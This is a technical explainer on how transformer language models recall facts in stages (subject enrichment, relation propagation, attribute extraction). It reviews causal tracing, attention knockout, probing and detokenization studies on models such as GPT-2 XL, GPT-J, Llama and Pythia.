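# How Language Models Extract Facts in Stages: Subject, Relation and Attribute Across the Layers

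## What a factual query is and how a transformer processes it

Large language models store a good deal of factual knowledge in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can produce it without an outside source. Given the text "Beats Music is owned by", even a fairly small model continues with "Apple". The model learned this fact in training, which left it spread over millions of parameters. For several years, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have been tracing how such facts get from the parameters to the output.

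A fact of this kind has a subject, a relation and an attribute, written (s, r, a). Here they are Beats Music, "is owned by" and Apple. *Factual Association*, a set of course notes by Kowshik and Feucht (2024), uses the triplet (Miles Davis, plays instrument, trumpet). A factual query supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute as its next token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), the central study of this process, defines the parts rather loosely. It counts every token outside the subject as the relation, and it takes the attribute to be whatever token the model predicts, which for "Washington" may be only "Wash". The study also kept only queries that the models completed correctly, about 1,200 for each of two models, so its results describe successful recall, whereas failed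 recall might break down at any step.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare name can take several tokens, as when "Pietro Mennea" becomes Piet, ro, Men, nea. For simplicity, we treat the running example, "Beats Music is owned by", as five tokens, one per word. Each token has its own position, and the two that matter most are the last subject position (Music) and the last position (by), from which the model predicts what comes next.

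The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest version of GPT-2, and passes all five vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron", the feed-forward part). Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, so that for position $i$ at layer $\ell$

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

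where $x_i^{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the previous layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ the attention output and $m_i^{\ell}$ the MLP output. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps that matter little for the analysis.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. One layer writes to it, any later layer can read from it, and what a layer has written stays there unless another layer actively cancels it.

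After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "by" with an output matrix, which gives a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and "Apple" gets the highest one. The final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added to it, so fact recall can partly be traced by finding which component added the part that favors "Apple", at which layer, and where that component's input came from.

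Position matters because an MLP processes each position's vector separately, and only attention moves information between positions. The vector at "by" initially contains no information about Beats Music, so any information about the company that affects the prediction must reach that position through attention at some layer.

A mask also prevents each position from attending to later ones, because a model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token. At "Beats", the model therefore cannot determine whether "Music" or "Electronics" follows, or whether the word is a verb. "Music" is the first position where the whole name is available, and the only such position within the subject.

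The vectors at "Beats" and "Music" are identical whether the prompt continues with "is owned by" or "was founded in". The model therefore computes what it can about the subject at those positions without the relation, and the result has to serve for any question that might follow. All five positions go through the layers in parallel, so the relation is unavailable there because later positions can't influence earlier ones, not because it is processed later. When the relation comes first, as in "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is", the subject positions can draw on it.

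### Attention heads and MLPs

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add up their outputs. A head's work divides into two questions: where to look, and what to copy from there. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the first question has the answer

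$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ scores how well position $j$ matches what position $i$ is looking for, $d_h$ is the internal size of the head, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The second matrix, $W_{OV}$, settles what the head copies:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

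Suppose a head at "by" gives "Music" a weight of 0.8 and each of the other four positions 0.05 (invented numbers). Most of what the head adds to the vector at "by" is then a transformed copy of the vector at "Music". The transformation can also map a token to related tokens. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that the $W_{OV}$ matrix of one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps the token "iPod" to a list that includes Macintosh, Mac and Apple.

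Where a head attends and what it copies are separable questions, and Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this in very small models with a single layer of attention. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The word "in" or "at" influences how strongly the head attends to "keep", but not what it copies from it. The same limit applies to factual queries. When the subject comes first, a given head copies the same content from "Music" whether the relation is the owner or the founding year. The relation can only change how strongly that head attends to "Music". To pick out one attribute among many, the relation has to change which heads attend to the subject, or act in some later step.

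The MLP works more like a lookup table. The idea that a matrix can store pairs of items is an old one, and Kowshik and Feucht trace it to a paper from 1973. To store keys $k_i$ with values $v_i$, one adds up the products $v_i k_i^{\top}$ into a single matrix. Multiplying that matrix by $k_i$ then returns $v_i$, exactly if the keys are at right angles to one another and have length one, and approximately otherwise. A transformer's MLP has a similar form, with a filter in the middle:

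$$m = \sum_{u} f(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector. Each key $k_u$ detects a pattern in $x$, and each value $v_u$ is what the MLP adds when that pattern is present. The function $f$ passes good matches between $x$ and the keys and suppresses poor ones.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this reading on a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys and showed annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. One key in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers generally responded to surface features, such as a shared last word, while keys in the upper layers responded to topics.

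However, a layer combines many values rather than retrieving one fact from one slot. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token matched none of the top tokens of the individual values. In the running example, one of the values that contribute most at the subject "Beats Music" in layer 20 of GPT-2 promotes the tokens Technologies, Apple, iPod, iOS, cloud and software. This looks like a general association with a certain kind of technology company rather than a record that Apple owns Beats Music.

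Newer models have changed the details of the transformer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main variants, including the grouped-query attention and gated MLPs of Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only some of many parallel MLPs. All of these still add their outputs to a residual stream, so researchers can ask the same questions about each layer.

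### Four tools for looking inside

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, applies the output matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of tokens. If "Apple" ranks high in the projection of the vector at "Music", that vector already favors the answer. Much of the method's popularity comes from needing no training, but it assumes that intermediate vectors have the same format as final ones, and in early layers they often don't. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got nothing interpretable from it before layer 21. Their variant, which trains a small correction for each layer, did better. However, Barez and colleagues point out that the correction may hide intermediate steps because it is trained to match the model's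 final prediction. Neither version shows whether later layers use the information an observer can read from a vector.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one vector with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that vector carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country identifies the parts of the model that handle the relation, but not the parts that treat both prompts alike.

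The direction of the patch matters too. Researchers can put a vector from an intact run into a corrupted one to test whether it is enough to restore the answer, or put a corrupted vector into an intact run to test whether the answer depends on the original. Causal tracing, an early version of the first test, corrupts the subject with random noise. The two tests can disagree. If the answer needs two components, restoring only one of them has no effect, but corrupting either one destroys the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect. A vector that restores the answer also contains everything earlier layers added to it, so a successful patch at layer 15 doesn't show where the information came from.

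Knockout removes a part of the computation instead of replacing it. One version sets the output of an attention or MLP part to zero. Another, attention knockout, sets the mask between two chosen positions to minus infinity, so that nothing passes directly between them at that layer. If the probability of "Apple" then drops, the prediction depended on that route. The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that the positions don't share information, because the information may have crossed at an earlier layer. To reduce this problem, Geva and colleagues (2023) block several neighboring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking more layers doesn't stop other components from compensating for what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) examined this in factual recall and found that after one attention layer was disabled, another changed its output and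 partly compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the replacement at about 70 percent of the original contribution. A knockout can therefore make an important component look minor, though it seldom makes one look irrelevant.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether the subject is a company. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too simple. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that more powerful probes may infer features that play no role in the network itself. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects its own capacity more than the content of the vectors.

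### The three-stage account

Geva and colleagues (2023) used all but the last of these tools to develop a three-stage account of fact recall. In the first stage, subject enrichment, the MLPs of the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject position, so that the vector at "Music" carries associations such as Apple, streaming and software. In the second, relation propagation, information about "is owned by" moves to the last position in the prompt. In the third, attribute extraction, attention heads in later layers use the information there to copy the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject position. This account is a hypothesis, and one part could be wrong while others hold. The subject vector might contain many attributes that no head ever extracts, or the answer might arrive by several routes at once. The first evidence for the account came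 from GPT-2 XL (2019, 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 28 layers, 6 billion parameters), which are small and old by current standards.

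## The order in which relation and subject reach the last position

To predict "Apple", the model needs information about both the subject and the relation at the last position. Researchers have mainly used two methods to find out where and when attention brings this information there. Causal tracing came first and located two places in the network that matter for the answer. Attention knockout then showed which routes the information takes and suggested that the relation reaches the last position before the subject does.

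### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL on each prompt under three conditions. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenters save the vector at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt concerns.
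3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but one vector, at one position and one layer, gets its clean value back. The rest of the computation continues from there without further interference. The experimenters repeat this for every position and layer.

Two differences in the probability of the answer $a$ summarize the result:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(a) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(a) \qquad \mathrm{IE}_i^{\ell} = P_{\text{restored } x_i^{\ell}}(a) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(a)$$

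The total effect (TE) is the drop in probability that the noise causes, and the indirect effect (IE) is the part of that drop that restoring a single vector reverses.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right token from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring only the vector at the last subject position in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring vectors at the last position in the final layers also recovered the answer, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position. The new finding was the early site, at the end of the subject's name and only a third of the way through the network.

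Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored those of ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject position, restoring the MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention raised it by only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position, where its effect peaked around layer 32 and brought the answer's probability to 16.5 percent.

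Restoring a vector in an early layer might work because the vector already holds the fact, or because later MLPs at the same position compute the fact from it. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such difference between layers. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the last position. They then tested this by editing facts in a single MLP layer.

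The last subject token doesn't always carry the decisive information. When the model was asked who makes Windows Media Player, the vectors at "Windows" mattered most. Its answer about where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on the title "Madame", so it looks more like a guess from a French form of address than knowledge of her life.

### How well the early site holds up

Adding noise is a crude way to remove a subject, because it produces vectors the model never receives in normal use. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. On 145 pairs of prompts, noise produced a clear MLP peak near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers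 they restored at once. Restoring several layers together also produced a sharper peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. They found tentative signs of this in another task, where noise disturbed the behavior of attention heads, though they don't call the noise results illusory. The two methods also remove different information. After a swap, the prompt still names a famous European landmark, so a restored vector only has to supply what distinguishes one landmark from the other. After noise, the vector may also have to supply the information that the subject is a landmark. The early site is therefore probably real, but its height is weak evidence of how exclusively the MLPs there are responsible for a fact.

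The same pattern appears in other models. Meng and colleagues found the same two sites in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention at the subject in the first layers mattered more there than in GPT-2. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) traced capital-city facts in Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, to similar layers whichever language the prompt was in.

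The Qwen family fits this pattern less well. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and found the early MLP site in the GPT and Llama families. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers at the last subject position also had a large effect. Their follow-up tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated reduced it by only 8 percent, while severing the corresponding MLP layers reduced it by 84 percent. But when they set the early attention outputs to zero, far fewer of the model's top predictions were related to the subject.

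Choe and colleagues take this to mean that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in attention, but they do not settle on a cause. A more modest reading is that a large effect at the subject's last token may reflect how the model combines the name's tokens rather than where it stores the fact, because when the subject opens the prompt, attention at that token can draw only on the name.

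### Attention knockout

Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so the relation's words are intact in all three runs, and restoring a vector can't show how the relation reaches the last position. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention between positions.

To stop position $i$ from attending to position $j$ at layer $\ell$, they changed the attention mask $M$, which the model adds to the scores before the softmax:

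$$M_{ij}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

The blocked weights become exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. The invented head from earlier attends mostly to "Music" and equally to the other four tokens. If "by" can no longer attend to "Beats" and "Music", then "is", "owned" and "by" get a third each. A knockout therefore removes the blocked inputs and amplifies the others, and some of the damage may come from the amplification.

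Geva and colleagues took 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of factual statements. They blocked attention from the last position to one group of tokens at a time, in a window of layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J) that they moved through the network. The groups were the subject, the other tokens before the last one, and the last position itself. In the running example these are "Beats Music", "is owned" and "by". One word of the relation is therefore at the last position from the start, and blocking attention to the other tokens can't remove it.

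Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other tokens had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it cut the probability by 35 to 45 percent. Most subject information came from the last subject token. GPT-2 XL usually kept its prediction when the last position could attend to that token but to no other part of the name. When the blocked tokens included the last subject token, the probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent.

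Blocking attention from the last position to the relation had its largest effect in early layers. The last position could still attend to "owned" in later layers, but the prediction didn't recover. Either the heads that read the relation are mostly in those early layers, or later steps at the last position depend on having the relation by then. Both explanations fit a sequence in which the relation arrives first and then influences what attention brings over from the subject.

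The order stayed the same across several changes to the experiment. Geva and colleagues varied the window from one layer to 21 and found the same two peaks, with larger drops for larger windows. The one exception was GPT-2 XL, where blocking the relation in a single layer had no visible effect, probably because the transfer takes place over several layers. They also used gradients to calculate how much each vector contributes to the answer's score, without blocking anything. By this measure, the subject tokens matter until about two-thirds of the way through the network, while the relation tokens matter in the first few layers, after which the last position matters instead.

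### The first position and reversed prompts

The size of the drops is less certain than their order, because GPT-like models depend heavily on the first position in the prompt, whatever token is there. Blocking that position usually lowers the probability of the answer considerably. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject includes the first position, so part of the drop from knocking out the subject may come from blocking that position.

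Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment without blocking the first position. The largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other tokens shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. Both effects still peaked at the same separate layers, but about a third of the original 60 percent drop seems to come from blocking the first position.

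When the relation comes before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is", subject information reaches the last position in the same range of layers as when the subject opens the prompt. Critical information from the other tokens arrives earlier in both cases, so word order doesn't explain the order of arrival. Blocking the relation did more damage when it came first, and the damage extended across all layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the relation occupying the first position in these prompts.

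The evidence for this order is less clear outside GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral and several versions of Mamba, an architecture that passes a running state along the text instead of using attention. Mamba's computation can be rewritten in a form that resembles attention, which makes an equivalent knockout possible. The main comparison used 672 CounterFact queries that every model in it completed correctly.

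In every model, the answer depended on information flowing directly from the subject to the last position in the late-intermediate layers. GPT-2 also relied strongly on flow from the relation in the very early layers, whereas the Mamba models relied on it mainly in the later ones. Endy and colleagues report that the Llama 3 and Mistral models share the late transfer of the subject, but they do not include an early transfer of the relation among the common features. The late arrival of the subject therefore appears fairly general, while there is less support for the early arrival of the relation.

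### Where information is enough and where it travels

Causal tracing identifies vectors that hold enough information to restore some of the answer, while knockout identifies the direct connections on which the answer depends. Causal tracing therefore points to layer 15 for the subject, and knockout to higher layers. By layer 15, the vector at "Music" contains much of the information used in the prediction, but it passes through more layers at the same position before attention moves that information to the last position. The two methods agree better at the last position, since the attention peak that Meng and colleagues found around layer 32 is also in the upper part of the network.

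Information can leak past a knockout through unblocked layers or through another position. The tokens "is" and "owned" come after "Music" and can attend to it in the early layers. Some information about Beats Music may therefore move to "owned" first and reach "by" from there, which a block between "Music" and "by" would not prevent.

The main finding about the subject holds despite leakage. If blocking the direct route does serious damage, the model needs that route, even if some information also gets through by another. Leakage casts more doubt on the finding about the relation, because a knockout identifies a route but not the information it carries, as Endy and colleagues also point out. When blocking "is" and "owned" lowers the probability of "Apple", the lost information could be the relation, or partly subject information that those positions had already picked up. In reversed prompts,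 the subject tokens can instead attend to the relation and pass it on.

The output can change for reasons other than lost information. In Mamba-1, cutting the last position off from itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues had no explanation for this.

### Recall, heuristics and guesses

Strong flow from the subject does not guarantee that the model is recalling a true fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found large attention contributions from the subject in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, both for correct facts and for hallucinations associated with the subject. Only hallucinations unrelated to the subject showed consistently weaker flow.

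Models can also reach correct answers in different ways. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling Lindgren's birthplace or inferring it from her Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) separates four cases, using a dataset built for each of three models: GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2.

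- **Exact recall.** The answer is correct and appears among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the question. The subject's Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views, a sign that the model probably met the fact in training, and none of the filters for shortcuts responds. An example is "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", completed with "Singapore".
- **Heuristics.** The answer is equally stable, but the subject is an invented name, so the model can't have memorized anything about it. GPT-2 XL makes "Hirashima Hideyoshi" a citizen of Japan because of the name. It makes "Balo Windhair" a citizen of Canada because the wording of the prompt favors Canada whoever the subject is.
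- **Guesswork.** The answer is of the right type but appears for only one of the rewordings, and the subject is obscure. An example is "Sonar Kollektiv originated in", completed with "Russia" (the right answer is Berlin).
- **Generic text.** The prompt is an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia, cut off at a point where no fact has to follow.

The experimenters use simple filters for shortcuts. For example, they detect a bias in the prompt by replacing the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checking whether the same answer still ranks among the top ten.

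Causal tracing gave different results for each case. With exact recall, the MLPs at the last subject position in the middle layers showed a clear peak, as Meng and colleagues had found. With generic text there was no such peak, and the late layers at the last position mattered instead. Guesswork also depended on those late layers, while heuristics had no decisive position. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in equal parts, the average showed the peak again, although two-thirds of the examples didn't show it individually. An average over correct answers can therefore seem to describe all of them when it mainly reflects one group. The Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

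The knockout results for GPT-2 XL also split by case:

| Case | Largest drop, subject blocked | Largest drop, other tokens blocked in early layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% |
| Heuristics | almost none | 20% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

For exact recall, the subject contributes more than the 60 percent that Geva and colleagues measured, and the other tokens contribute much less in the early layers than the 45 percent they reported. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier figures average prompts where the model recalled the fact with prompts where it guessed. This weakens the second stage of the three-stage account more than the others. The relation must still reach the last position, because otherwise the model couldn't tell whether to give an owner or a founding year, but the large early peak may be due in good part to prompts where the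 model knew little about the subject and relied on the wording.

The earlier sample gives some reason to believe this. Among the 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found 510 that may rest on heuristics and about 478 that may be exact recall. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the answer. Eight prompts contain the word "not", which makes the "correct" completion false. For example, "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the" is completed with "French".

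The filters meant to separate exact recall from guessing miss some shortcuts, and the 1,322 examples of exact recall for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 different facts. The last position also had larger effects in every case when the model gave its prediction a low probability. Since exact recall tends to come with high confidence, some of the contrast between recall and guessing may be due to confidence. Nearly all the prompts begin with the subject, so the experiment can't show whether the relation's early peak shrinks in the same way when the relation comes first.

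## How early layers build up the representation of the subject

Causal tracing located an early site at the last subject position but didn't show what the MLPs there compute. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to identify "Beats" and "Music" together as the name of a particular company and add what it learned about that company in training, such as its connection with Apple. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately, although the same layers may carry out both.

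### From word pieces to an entity

Tokenizers split text by how often strings occur, with little relation to meaning. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7B cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. The pieces "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" have nothing to do with running until the model combines them into the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea. The model converts such pieces into a vector for the whole word or name, a process researchers call detokenization.

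Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and shuffled the tokens among them to make meaningless strings, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier, which labels a vector by its four nearest neighbors, reached 89 percent accuracy in separating the two groups at the last token, but only 61 percent at the next-to-last token. If the classifier had relied only on which tokens often occur together, it should have done well at both positions, so the difference seems to depend on the word being complete.

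Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether the vector identifies the particular word. They took words that are normally a single token and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Since "cats" has its own starting vector, they could check whether the vector at "ts" came to resemble that vector more than any other token's starting vector. At layer 15 it did for more than 80 percent of the split words and about 40 percent of misspelled words.

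Words and names that always take several tokens have no starting vector for comparison. A technique called Patchscopes avoids the need for one by having the model itself decode the word's vector. Researchers save the vector at the word's last token, then run the model on "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" with the saved vector in place of X. If the model writes out the full word, that vector alone was enough to identify it. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B did this for 64 percent of multi-token words. For about 23 percent, it failed with vectors from every layer. The model may not represent those words as units, or their vectors may not be in a form it can use as input.

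The merging seems to start with attention. In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, more than a one-token word attends to what comes before it. This attention then falls by up to 90 percent. After that, the MLPs add a vector for the whole word. To test whether these additions matter, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They then removed only the MLP outputs whose vocabulary projection matched the full word, which affected about 5 percent of the layers. The share of words they could identify from the last token fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs changed little.

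They then repeated the removal on a factual query, "The capital of … is", with country names split into two tokens. Accuracy fell from 88 to 41 percent when they removed the outputs that matched the country's name, and to 74 percent when they removed random ones. Recalling the capital therefore depends partly on first recognizing the country, though not all of the 47-point drop is specific to recognition, since the random removals also lowered accuracy.

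Merging also changes what a probe can read from the vector. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbors from a single vector. They applied the probes to subjects from 5,063 CounterFact prompts that Llama-2-7B completes correctly. At the last subject position, accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, a probe could soon recover neither "Star" nor "Wars" reliably. The drop was much weaker at earlier tokens of the name, and for one-token subjects, probes could almost always recover the preceding token. The same drop appeared for multi-token words and in Llama-3-8B.

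Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it combines them. However, in the Patchscopes experiment, the same model could often still spell out a word from its vector in layers 5 to 7. The vector therefore still determines the tokens, even if a linear probe can't read them, so "erasure" is probably more a change of format than a loss of information.

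The effect is also too irregular to identify individual names reliably. Feucht and colleagues turned it into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\left(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i \in \{-2,-1\}} \pm\,\delta(t,i)\right)$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token $i$ places away. The sign is positive if that token lies inside the sequence and negative if it lies outside, so the score is highest when erasure stops exactly at the boundaries of the sequence. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. About 45 percent of these were multi-token words or named entities, but the method missed about 98 percent of such words and entities in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5 percent of the sequences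 were such words or entities.

### What the athlete study could and could not explain

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out, down to individual neurons, how a model gets from recognizing a name to recalling facts about the person. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, the narrow task of naming the sport of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50 percent probability. Names suit this purpose because many people share a first name or a surname, so neither part alone is usually enough to determine the sport.

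The Google DeepMind study reduced the early part of the computation to two steps. In layers 0 and 1, attention copies the earlier parts of the name to its last token. For two-token names, the result is close to a simple sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the athlete's sport.

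The team built its classifier from the model's own weights, combining the output matrix with the weights of an attention head in layer 16 that copies the sport onward. The classifier identified the right sport for about 90 percent of the athletes by layer 6 and for 98 percent at layer 16. Accuracy fell only slightly when the model received just the name, with no question about sports, or when the team replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onward with their averages. With both changes, accuracy was 85 percent at layer 6 and up to 94 percent when the team included more layers. The model therefore loads the sport whether or not the context mentions sports, and it needs little attention to do so once the name is assembled.

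The MLPs are necessary because a sum of name parts is a poor basis for looking up facts. Any linear function $f$ of that sum satisfies

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

The function $f$ measures how strongly a name suggests basketball. If it gives both real players a high score, it must also give a high score to at least one of the swapped names. To avoid this, the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to the combination of the two parts of the name.

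A single neuron could detect the full name "Michael Jordan". Let $m$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and $j$ be 1 if the surname is Jordan, and 0 otherwise. Then $\max(0,\, m + j - 1)$ is positive only when both are present. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized example in which a neuron detects "Michael" together with "Jordan", and its output weights then add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the vector. Beckmann calls the detection "feature combination" and the retrieval of these facts "feature recall". The two are different interpretations of the same matrix multiplication, so Beckmann leaves open whether they really differ inside trained models. One proposed test is to measure how much of the weight behind an output feature comes from its largest input, since a high share would suggest recall.

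Pythia turned out to be less tidy than this. Google DeepMind tested the hypothesis that many neurons in layers 2 to 6 each detect full names independently and add all the facts about an athlete at once. Three results contradicted it:

- Cutting the connections between MLP layers, especially those leading out of layer 2, clearly worsened the predictions. Later layers therefore build on what earlier ones compute.
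- The team compared nine facts about Michael Jordan and found that the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance.
- Among the neurons that most directly affected the answer, typically only about 23 percent of the response specific to the full name arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input.

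Another hypothesis is also wrong in its pure form. It holds that the first few MLPs scramble each name into an arbitrary code, unlike the code of any other name, and that later MLPs use that code to look up facts. If so, no probe could read the sport during the scrambling layers, but probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. From the start, the MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. A weaker version may still be partly right, because most MLP outputs were, by the team's measure, 60 to 70 percent of the way to completely breaking the additive pattern in the equation above.

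The team did find one recognizable part, a neuron in layer 5 that responds to baseball players. It is more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", so it doesn't represent baseball alone.

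The researchers consider the attempt to explain these layers neuron by neuron mostly a failure. The task may be part of the reason. Knowing which sport Tim Duncan plays doesn't help predict which sport another athlete plays, so the model has to memorize each case, and training does little to make it store such facts in an orderly way. Their account of what the layers accomplish is better supported, though it is based on one model and one kind of fact.

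### How the subject vector gains attributes

Whether a vector contains an athlete's sport reveals little about how much else it contains. To measure this, Geva and colleagues defined the attributes rate. They apply vocabulary projection to a vector, take the 50 highest-ranked tokens, $T_{50}$, and count how many belong to a set $\mathcal{A}_s$ of tokens associated with the subject $s$:

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap \mathcal{A}_s|}{50}$$

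The tokens in each subject's set come from a search that retrieves 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and keeps those with the subject's exact name in the text or title. The set leaves out common words and very short tokens. This gives about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. Since the model's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, a random selection would score about 2 percent.

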